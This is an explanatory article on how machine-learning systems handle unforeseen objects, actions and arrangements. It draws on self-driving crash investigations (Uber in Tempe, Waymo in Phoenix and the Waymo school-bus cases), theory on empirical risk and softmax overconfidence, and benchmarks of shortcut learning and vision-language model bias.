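# Compositional reasoning about objects and relationships, and the robustness of machine learning to unforeseen objects

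## What counts as an unforeseen object or action?

In machine learning, compositional reasoning means working out what is happening in a scene from the objects in it, their properties and the relations between them. Researchers study it partly for its own sake and partly because systems that learn from examples often fail when they meet an unforeseen object, one of a kind absent both from their training examples and from their designers' list of categories. They can also fail at an unforeseen action, a behaviour that the examples never showed for that kind of object. For example, a system can learn to recognise bicycles from thousands of pictures, and learn from recorded traffic how cyclists usually move, but still fail when an object or its behaviour is unforeseen. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under such conditions. A person who sees something strange on the road can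 usually still reason that it has wheels, that someone is pushing it, and that it will therefore go where the pusher goes. Much of the research tests whether a machine can do the same, and how much that would help.

Accidents involving self-driving cars are among the best-documented failures of this sort because investigators and regulators publish their findings. These accidents are also messier than laboratory examples.

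### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running experimental driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with a human operator at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

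After radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected an object, the software labeled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then used the label to assign the object a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally be assigned the goal of continuing along that lane. The software computed a likely path from the goal and the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it.

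Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and treated it as new. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could extrapolate a path from their measured speed for as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never labelled the woman as one.

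| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
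| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors first detected her at about 350 feet, and over the next four seconds they recorded a series of positions leading from the left side of the road towards the car's lane. The software discarded the positions recorded so far each time it changed her label.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that pause, braking within Uber's set limits could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation the software was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

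The NTSB gave three reasons why the software mispredicted her path: it failed to identify her as a pedestrian, it dropped the history of relabelled objects, and it had no way to assign anyone the goal of jaywalking. At least the last two were the result of engineers' decisions, so the evidence doesn't support blaming the misprediction solely on a neural network meeting something outside its training data. The people involved had also foreseen jaywalking. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber covered the hazard in their training.

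Human supervision also failed, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. The operator looked down towards her phone 23 times in about the last three minutes, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Uber's weak safety procedures contributed. The company had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

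After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a rerun in which Uber fed the recorded sensor data to its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. The new version contained many other changes, so we can't tell from the rerun how much the retained history contributed. Regardless, the original design was weak because the software could predict almost nothing about an object until it had settled on a label for it.

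### Phoenix, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards, straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup hung out at an angle, partly in the traffic lane to the right. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

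Waymo's website statement, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led its software to mispredict the pickup's motion. Waymo's report to the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), adds that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were at a marked steering angle, so the pickup stayed skewed and kept running to one side of the truck towing it.

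Phoenix is a cleaner example than Tempe in one respect, because Waymo traced the fault to the prediction of motion and no inattentive driver shared the blame. Tow trucks, pickups and towing are all common, and only the way they were combined in this scene was odd. A human driver who saw that the trucks were connected would have had little trouble guessing where the pickup was going.

It is less clear how far the case supports a theory of machine learning. Waymo left the "cause" field of the recall form blank, so an outsider cannot tell whether the bad prediction came from a learned model or a rule an engineer wrote. We also don't know whether the software represented the two trucks as joined, or what path it expected the pickup to take. The second collision adds little, since it shows only that the same software repeated its error in the same scene. The scene was also rare. Waymo called it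 exceptionally rare, and its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver by the time of the recall.

### A fix that may not have held

Waymo updated all 444 affected cars within about a month of the Phoenix collisions. Uber had also rewritten the parts of its software that failed in Tempe. Fixing failures after they happen is normal engineering, and it often works. A more recent Waymo case raises the question of how many similar failures one repair prevents.

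American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, but in autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, a car that had correctly stopped could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo sent a correction to its fleet of 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025.

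A year later, on 9 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the recorded violations had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin, Texas, and six in Atlanta. The query is meant to establish whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

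Nobody has yet established that cause, and there may be several. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, describes one incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo maintains that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

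A stopped school bus is a highly foreseeable part of traffic, so it doesn't count as an unforeseen object. In this case, a patch may have failed. Engineers can test a patch on the scenes they already know about, but similar scenes are harder to list.

### New objects, new actions, new arrangements

People who say that a system failed because the situation was "novel" may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

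Sometimes the object itself is of a new kind. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a vision system that his team at Oregon State University built to identify freshwater stream insects, whose populations scientists track as a sign of the streams' health. The team trained it on images of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and it did well on test images of the same groups. But a real net also brings up leaves, twigs, worms and other bugs. The training method had divided all possible images among the 54 groups, so the system had to classify even a twig as one of these insects. The team tried having the system abstain when its confidence was low, but at the confidence threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected about a fifth of the insects it knew and accepted about a fifth of the foreign objects.

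In other cases, a familiar object behaves in an unfamiliar way. If an empty van rolls backwards down a hill, a system may label it correctly as a van but have predicted that it would stay parked. The case of the woman in Tempe partly fits this description, because Uber's software had a category for pedestrians but did not include crossing mid-block among their possible goals. However, the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber's operators had also seen people cross there, so the behaviour may have been in the software's data even though it was missing from its list of goals.

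The Phoenix case involved familiar objects in a new arrangement. The pickup was also moving in a new way, tail first and at a slant, but that motion resulted from its relation to the tow truck. Software that represents towing can treat the scene as an unusual arrangement and predict fairly easily that the pickup will keep moving with the tow truck, while software without any representation of towing can only register a pickup moving abnormally.

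Systems with different vocabularies can describe the same scene differently. A system with the terms "person", "bicycle" and "pushes" can describe a person pushing a bicycle as an arrangement of two familiar things, but a system that must choose one of four labels for the whole ensemble has no good option. This may be why Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman in Tempe, but this is a guess, since the NTSB did not establish the reason.

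Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. Before the fatal crash, another Uber test car had hit a bent bollard that leaned from a bicycle lane into the car's lane. A bollard is a known kind of object, and this one was stationary, but its shape and position were unusual. It could count as a new arrangement or, less naturally, as a new object. The NTSB mentions the incident only in passing and gives no cause. Dividing cases into objects, actions and arrangements helps identify what a system's knowledge lacked, but nobody has published that information for the bollard collision.

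### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that each come with the correct answer. In Dietterich's notation, the training data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), where each x is an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and each y is the answer the model should give for it. In classification, the answer is a category label from a list that the designers fix in advance, such as the 54 insect groups or Uber's four kinds of object.

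Training also needs a set H of candidate functions, for instance all the functions that a neural network of a certain size can compute, and a loss function L(ŷ, y), which measures how bad it is to answer ŷ when the truth is y. Training then searches for the function h in H that makes the total loss on the examples as small as possible:

minimise over h in H:  L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(x_N), y_N)

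If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, this total is the number of mistakes on the training data. In practice, designers use smoother losses and add a penalty for overly complicated functions, which might otherwise memorise the examples. They want a function that also answers correctly for new inputs. Dietterich points out that learning theory guarantees this only when the new inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift, whether it comes from a change of weather or the appearance of a new species.

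A category label describes very little of a scene. "Pickup truck" is a correct label for the vehicle in Phoenix, but it omits the important facts that another truck was pulling the vehicle, that it faced backwards, and that it stuck out into the next lane. A fuller description needs several basic elements, called primitives, and a way to combine them. Primitives can be parts, properties, relations or actions. The sentence "a tow truck tows a pickup that faces backwards" combines two kinds of object, one relation and one property.

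Compositional generalisation means correctly handling a new combination of primitives when training has shown each primitive, but not that combination. It is attractive because the possible combinations far outnumber the primitives. If a system knows ten kinds of road object and five relations, such as towing, carrying and following, there are 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 descriptions of the form "A tows B" or "A carries B", including those where both objects are of the same kind. Ten well-chosen training scenes can show every kind of object in both positions and every relation twice. The other 490 descriptions are new combinations of familiar elements. Adding one property, whether the second object faces forwards or backwards, doubles the total to 1,000, but ten scenes can still cover all the elements. Many of these combinations are absurd, such as a bicycle carrying a bus. But a designer who wanted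 an example of each would have a list that doubles with every further two-valued property, with the backwards pickup somewhere far down it.

This arithmetic shows how much a model could gain by generalizing from the ten scenes to the other 490, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the ten would get the others right.

It also leaves out the twig. A system could handle every combination of its primitives and still be unable to handle an element that is not among them. New combinations of familiar elements and new elements are separate problems, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the other.

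The line between a new element and a new combination depends on the choice of primitives. A twig is a new element for a system whose primitives are 54 kinds of insect. If the primitives were shapes and textures, such as "thin", "brown", "branching" and "without legs", the twig might be a new combination of familiar elements. If they were pixel values, the distinction would be empty, since every digital photograph is a combination of familiar pixel values. A claim that a system generalises compositionally therefore means little until its author has said which primitives the system has and shown that training covered them.

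### Systematicity and unknown unknowns

The idea that understanding should carry over from one combination to another long predates self-driving cars. Its best-known modern statement is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They used the word "systematicity" for the fact that mental abilities come in related groups. For example, someone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this as a challenge to the neural networks of their day. Applied to road scenes, it would mean that a system that can make sense of a tow truck pulling a car should be able to use the same ability to make sense of a car pulling a tow truck.

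Systematicity concerns what a mind or machine can do with elements it already has. The terms for what it lacks came later, in Dietterich's article, which began as his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He borrowed them from Donald Rumsfeld, who made them famous in 2002 as US defence secretary. For Dietterich, known unknowns are uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, as when a diagnostic program assigns probabilities to several diseases. Unknown unknowns are aspects of the world that the system's models do not capture at all. He used this distinction to divide the history of AI into periods. Research up to the mid-1980s dealt with fully known worlds such as chess, work on known unknowns began around 1980, and he believed that unknown unknowns had now become the field's central difficulty.

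Dietterich gives two reasons why we can't get rid of unknown unknowns by building a complete model of the world. The first is that nobody can list every condition for an outcome or every consequence of an action. A car engine will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but also, in the field's stock example, only if "There is no potato in the tail pipe". The second reason is statistical and would apply even if a complete model were possible. As a rough rule, a learned model's error rate grows with the model's complexity and shrinks with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous number of examples. He concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

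These definitions depend on what the system's models contain, not on what its makers know. Uber's staff knew about jaywalkers, but jaywalking was not among the goals that its software could assign. An unknown unknown can therefore become a known unknown. For software with no representation of towing, the angle between a pickup and the truck that pulls it is an unknown unknown. If its designers add the relation and treat the angle as a quantity to estimate, the angle becomes a known unknown, and the software can assign probabilities to positions that no training example showed. That is a large part of the appeal of describing scenes through objects and relations. The twig in the net is harder to handle this way, because someone or something would first have to supply the terms for describing it.

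## Why does supervised training leave a network unprepared?

Dietterich's insect classifier had to label every twig as an insect, and nothing in its training discouraged this. Such a failure can have several causes. The training loss may not cover the new object, the classifier must assign its confidence to known labels, and the network may have learned cues that work only in its training pictures. Fixing one of these causes can leave the others in place.

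### An average over the examples

Dividing the total training loss by N, the number of examples, gives the average loss of a candidate function h:

R(h) = (1/N) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(x_N), y_N)]

Researchers call R(h) the empirical risk, and the search for the function that makes it smallest empirical risk minimisation.

The formula depends only on h's answers to the N training pictures. Suppose a second function g gives the same answers as h on those pictures but answers "stonefly" for every other possible picture. Each term in the sum is the same for both functions, so R(g) = R(h), and the formula gives no reason to prefer h. A twig that isn't among the training pictures has no term in the sum.

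More examples of the same sort do little to change this. As N grows, the average approaches the expected loss, in which each type of scene counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If one scene in 10,000 shows a vehicle under tow and each mistake has a loss of 1, getting all of these scenes wrong adds only 0.0001 to a model's average loss. If no scene shows one, being unable to handle them adds nothing. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still fail at every scene of a rare type.

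### Confidence that has to go somewhere

A typical classifier first computes a score for each label, which can be any number. It then turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into confidences with a formula called the softmax:

confidence in label k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K))

Suppose the labels are stonefly, caddisfly and mayfly, and a picture gets the scores 2, 1 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48. Dividing each by the total gives 71%, 26% and 4% (the extra 1% comes from rounding).

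The confidences add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, and they depend only on the differences between the scores. The scores −8, −9 and −11 give the same 71%, 26% and 4%, so a picture that matches every label badly can get the same confidences as one that matches stonefly fairly well. Larger differences give higher confidence. Multiplying the original scores by five, to 10, 5 and −5, raises stonefly's confidence to 99.3%, although the ranking is the same and the network has no new evidence.

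*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that something very like this multiplication happens to inputs far from the training data. The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input, plus a constant.

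Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two labels tie for the highest rate, one score pulls ahead of the rest without limit, and the network's confidence in that label approaches 100%. Ties occur only in exceptional directions unless two labels have the same linear function in a region, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

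Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each score is a sum of contributions from the training examples, and each contribution shrinks as the input gets farther from that example. Far from all the examples, the scores approach zero, and Hein and colleagues proved that each of the K labels then gets a confidence close to 1/K.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and α can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its top confidence averaged 95% on new pictures of the same ten kinds and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Confidence spread evenly over the ten kinds would have been 10% for each. The difference between 95% and 80% helps somewhat to tell the two sets apart, but a confidence threshold that accepted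 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Training can reduce this overconfidence. When Hein and colleagues also trained the network to be undecided about random noise, its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. But a new kind of object may not be far from the training data. A photograph of a twig in a tray has much in common with one of an insect in a tray. In the noise experiment, confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of animals and everyday objects, stayed at 76%.

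### Features that training can drop

Suppose a network is trained to sort vehicles into cars, vans and trucks. A tow bar between two of them doesn't help with the sorting, so the loss is the same whether or not the network's internal encoding of the picture keeps it. But a later task might depend entirely on the tow bar.

*LAVA* (2022) calls this problem "supervision collapse", an idea it credits to Doersch and colleagues. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on 712 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then gave it unfamiliar pictures and found the training pictures with the most similar encodings. For a clip-art Mona Lisa, these were mostly book jackets. The encoding of a clip-art wheel was close to those of domes. The network had kept the information it needed to tell the 712 classes apart, but in these cases that wasn't enough to distinguish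 new objects from familiar ones.

These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the problem is. *Supervised Momentum Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2021) counted how often two or more of a picture's nearest neighbours came from the same training class. This happened in 55.3% of cases with a standard supervised method and in 39% with an alternative that also compared individual pictures with one another. Collapse therefore depends partly on how a network learns from its labels. A network may also keep a feature without using it, as some of the experiments below suggest.

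### Backgrounds, poses and companions

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in training but fails in use. The clearest demonstrations use artificial data. In ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each digit has its own colour during training, and the colours change for the test. In *Learning to Look* (2025), a standard network got 0.1% of the test digits right. Random guessing would have got about 10%, so the network was relying on colour, which gave it the wrong answer almost every time. A method that steered the network's attention towards the digits' shapes raised the score to 65%.

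In real photographs, the background often serves as the cue instead of colour. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used Waterbirds, a dataset in which each type of bird usually appears against a certain background, and found from heat maps that a standard network often attended to the background. *TopoPerception* (2025) points out that objects that frequently appear together can also become cues for each other.

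Such regularities can arise without anyone planning them. People mostly photograph chairs upright, from the front and in a room, so collections of online photographs mostly show them that way. To avoid this in *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects at home, with random instructions about which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object and which of three viewpoints to take. After checking the pictures, they had 50,000, covering 313 kinds of household object.

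Barbu and colleagues then tested six networks trained on ImageNet, dating from 2012 to 2018. For the 113 kinds of object in both collections, the networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Seven people scored around 95% on ObjectNet.

The study also tried to estimate how much background, rotation and viewpoint each contributed to the drop in accuracy. For one of the networks, the gap between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But the researchers ranked the conditions by accuracy separately for each kind of object, so some gap would have appeared even if the conditions made no difference. With only about 40 pictures of each kind of object in each room, chance could account for much of the background gap. This breakdown is therefore weaker evidence than the overall drop.

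The drop in accuracy on ObjectNet may have more than one cause. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that ImageNet networks learned from pictures of individual objects but were tested on whole scenes in ObjectNet, so some errors may come from naming the wrong object in the picture. The best models have largely closed the gap since then. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2% on the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, for a model trained on 5.4 billion captioned images. The same model scores 85.4% on ImageNet as a whole. These scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from more varied data.

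Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of pose in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object without any background, both upright and at odd angles, and had networks and people choose between two names for each picture. Five leading vision networks averaged 99.6% on the upright objects and 67.1% on the rotated ones (guessing gives 50%). People with unlimited time got 98.0% and 98.9%, respectively. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because another network had got them wrong, which biased the comparison against networks. On the remaining rotated pictures, the five networks still averaged 80%, while people were right almost every time.

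The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks. Ollikka and colleagues think such mistakes happen because networks rely more on details than people do, and less on overall structure. This would fit the 2018 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks tend to rely on texture and people on shape. The interpretation rests on a small number of pictures, and not every model had the weakness. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7% of the rotated objects right.

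*GestaltBench* (2026) tests more directly whether models can combine local cues into a whole. On the same 60 items, GPT-5.5 scored 18%, two other models scored 28% and 30%, and two people averaged 67%. Two people are a small sample, and the best model beat the human average in one of the test's 12 families of items. Still, recognising rotated objects doesn't seem to guarantee a general grasp of structure.

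### Familiar things with something changed

GPT-5.5 and Gemini are vision-language models, which train on images and text together and can answer questions about images. Their training is much broader than labelling photographs, but it also rewards good predictions on average. It penalizes a model only slightly for habitually giving the usual answer when that answer is nearly always right.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) looked for this habit in *ORIC* by asking about different objects in the same pictures. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced a question about a baseball bat with one about a vehicle, and both objects were there. They also asked about plausible objects that were absent, such as a sheep in a rural scene with only a cow. They tested GPT-5 and three other models using F1, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms. The models scored 96 to 100 on 50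 ordinary questions and about 58 to 61 on the 50 altered ones, not far above guessing.

Fifty questions is a small sample, and the effect was smaller on a set of 2,000 that Li and colleagues generated automatically. GPT-5 scored 79 on that set and found 71% of the unexpected objects that were present. The method favoured small objects, which are harder to see, but size doesn't explain the whole effect. GPT-5 found 84% of the large objects in this set, compared with 94% of those in an established test.

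Models can also fail when a familiar kind of object has an unusual feature. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has an ordinary picture and an altered one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% when counting the parts in the ordinary pictures and 49.5% in the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

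Poor counting can't be the main explanation, because 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures gave the usual number for that object. The models did worst when a part was missing, giving the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when there was an extra part. Errors on missing parts are also more worrying in practice, because vehicles are far more likely to be missing a wheel than to have an extra one.

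Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open-weight models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, so the main figures may understate what those two can do.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) had found an even larger effect in five earlier models. These models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged 17% accuracy on altered ones, and only 2% on animals with an extra leg. Removing the background raised the average to 38%, which suggests that the familiar setting encouraged the models to answer as if the pictures were unaltered.

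Vo and colleagues also checked whether information about the extra leg was still available inside vision-language models. A simple classifier using the encodings from the models' vision components counted the legs correctly about 95% of the time. Training hadn't discarded the evidence, at least for this feature, but the models still mostly answered with the usual number of legs.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 scored 78.3% on ordinary pictures but only 46.7% on altered ones. Their prompts reminded the model what is normally true before asking what the picture showed. The result is therefore harder to interpret, because it measures resistance to a misleading hint as well as ordinary perception.

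### More combinations than examples

Even a network that learned no shortcuts would have too few training examples to cover the possible combinations of objects, actions and relations. With 100 kinds of object and 20 actions, there are 100 × 20 = 2,000 object-action pairs. With 10 possible relations between two objects, there are 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 combinations, if order matters and both objects can be of the same kind. For three objects joined in a chain by two relations, such as a truck towing a car that a cyclist is following, there are 100³ × 10² = 100 million.

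A determined team could film 2,000 pairs, but finding 100,000 combinations in randomly collected scenes is much harder. Even if all the combinations were equally common and each scene showed one of them, seeing every combination at least once would take about 1.2 million scenes on average, because the last few take so long to appear. In practice, some combinations are much rarer than others. If one occurs once in ten million scenes, a random collection of a million scenes has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a collection of ten million still has about a 37% chance.

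ObjectNet, a collection of 50,000 pictures designed for variety, has 313 kinds of object, four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations. These make 313 × 4 × 3 × 50 = 187,800 nominal combinations, of which the pictures could cover at most 27%.

There are too many combinations to show a network every one, but it may not need to see them all. It has to get most of them right by generalising.

### Why networks generalise anyway

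Researchers routinely test networks on pictures that weren't in the training set, and the networks often get more than 90% right. They would be useless on these pictures if the training examples left every other answer completely open. This is a good objection to the argument from empirical risk, and it shows that something besides the examples must help determine what a network learns.

The rest comes from the network's design and the way engineers train it, which make some of the functions that fit the examples much more likely than others. Researchers call these preferences inductive biases.

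Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, so a filter that responds to a wheel on the left also responds to a wheel on the right, even if no training example had a wheel there. This works because moving an object sideways doesn't change what it is. The same is true of turning it in depth, but turning brings new surfaces into view, and the filters have no built-in way to handle that.

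Engineers can add a bias through the data too, for example by training on rotated copies of each picture. Ollikka and colleagues describe earlier work by Abbas and Deny in which networks trained this way did well when the whole picture was rotated, but badly when the object itself turned in depth, a related change that the training data didn't include.

Training also tends to favour easy cues. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) analyses this mathematically for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar encodings to altered copies of the same picture. If irrelevant features are easy to tell apart and survive the alterations, they can keep the network from learning the features that define the class.

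The coloured digits show why such a bias can be harmful. Classifying by colour and classifying by shape both fit the training examples perfectly, so the loss didn't favour either rule, and the network learned the easier one, colour. A built-in preference for shape would have prevented this, but it would hurt a network that had to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

Inductive biases also affect how a network behaves far from its training data. A ReLU network and a radial basis function network can fit the same examples, but away from those examples the ReLU network's scores continue in straight lines and its predictions approach certainty, while the radial basis function network's scores fade and its predictions favor no class. The training examples can't show which behavior is better in regions they don't cover, so the designer has to choose based on knowledge of the task.

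For road scenes, a helpful bias would let a network reuse what it learns about a relation across different objects, as convolution lets it reuse what it learns about a pattern across different positions. The network would learn what towing involves from a few kinds of vehicle and apply it to any other pair. Ordinary image classifiers have no such mechanism built in, so if they treat a new pair correctly, they must have learned to do so from their data.

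## How far do existing robustness methods help?

Some established methods for making image classifiers more robust change the training so that the network can handle a wider range of pictures, while others flag inputs that look unfamiliar. The training methods all rely on some part of the training distribution staying the same after deployment, so how much they help depends on which part changes.

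### Kinds of distribution shift

Training data come from a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives the chance of meeting picture x with the correct label y. It splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x) = P(x|y) × P(y)

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) defines three kinds of shift in terms of P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y). P(x) describes how common each picture is, and P(y) how common each label is. P(y|x) is the chance that y is the right label for picture x, and P(x|y) describes what objects with label y look like.

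In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) doesn't. Snow makes road scenes look different, but a truck in the snow should still be labeled a truck. In prior shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) doesn't, as when a car moves to a university town where bicycles are more common but look the same as elsewhere. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes but P(x) doesn't. If a regulator reclassified electric bicycles as motor vehicles, the same pictures would need different labels.

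All three definitions assume that the correct labels in deployment come from the training list. Suppose the list is car, truck and bicycle, and the system meets a Onewheel, a motorised board that balances on a single wheel. In the training distribution, the probabilities of the three labels add up to 1 for every picture, so "Onewheel" has probability 0. This can't be covariate shift, because covariate shift keeps P(y|x) fixed, and the old P(y|x) is wrong for a Onewheel. It can't be concept drift either, because concept drift keeps P(x) fixed, and pictures of Onewheels are new.

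Prior shift looks more promising, but it doesn't account for new classes. Even if we added "Onewheel" to the list and said that its probability rose from 0 in training to 0.001 in use, prior shift would also require P(x|Onewheel) to stay the same, and training data without any Onewheels don't define it. The usual correction weights each training example by its label's new frequency divided by the old one. For Onewheels, that would mean dividing 0.001 by zero, and there would be no examples to weight. Liu and colleagues therefore treat novelty as a separate change.

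What counts as novel still depends on the label list. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a system has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens and is then shown a tiger. If the tiger goes into the existing class, this is covariate shift, but a system with only the labels "dog" and "chicken" would need a new label. Coarse labels turn some new categories into milder shifts, but they give less information about each object.

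The closed-world assumption, as Liu and colleagues define it, rules out new classes but allows every other kind of shift. A method can therefore be very robust to distribution shift and still depend on this assumption.

### Changing the training

The simplest remedy is data augmentation. Engineers alter the training pictures in ways that don't affect the labels and train the network on the altered copies too. Dietterich's review talk *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) lists rotations, flips, pixel noise and simulated snow and rain. The method only suits covariate shifts that engineers can imagine and simulate, such as trucks appearing in snow. These alterations can't turn pictures of cars and bicycles into pictures of an unforeseen object such as a Onewheel.

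Adversarial training replaces the engineers' list of alterations with a search. For each training picture xᵢ, an algorithm looks for the small change δᵢ that raises the loss most, and the network trains on the changed picture with its original label:

minimise over h in H:  the sum over i of  max L(h(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ),  where each δᵢ has size at most ε

The limit ε keeps the changes small enough for the label to stay correct. A common choice allows each pixel to change by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. In his 2017 article, Dietterich explains that without a limit, an adversary can create a worst case so bad that preparing for it gives very poor solutions. He also describes a proof that for linear support vector machines, an older type of classifier, the ordinary penalty on complexity amounts to training against an adversary with a fixed total budget for changes.

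Adversarial training protects against covariate shift close to the training pictures. A picture of a twig normally differs from every picture of a stonefly by far more than ε. If a new kind of insect did look that similar to a known one, adversarial training could even make the new insect harder to spot, because it trains the network to give the known label to everything within ε of a training picture.

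Worst-group optimisation deals with the problem that an average loss can hide a rare type of scene. Engineers divide the training data into groups, such as waterbirds photographed on water and waterbirds photographed on land. They compute the average loss R_g(h) within each group g and minimise the largest:

minimise over h in H:  max over g of R_g(h)

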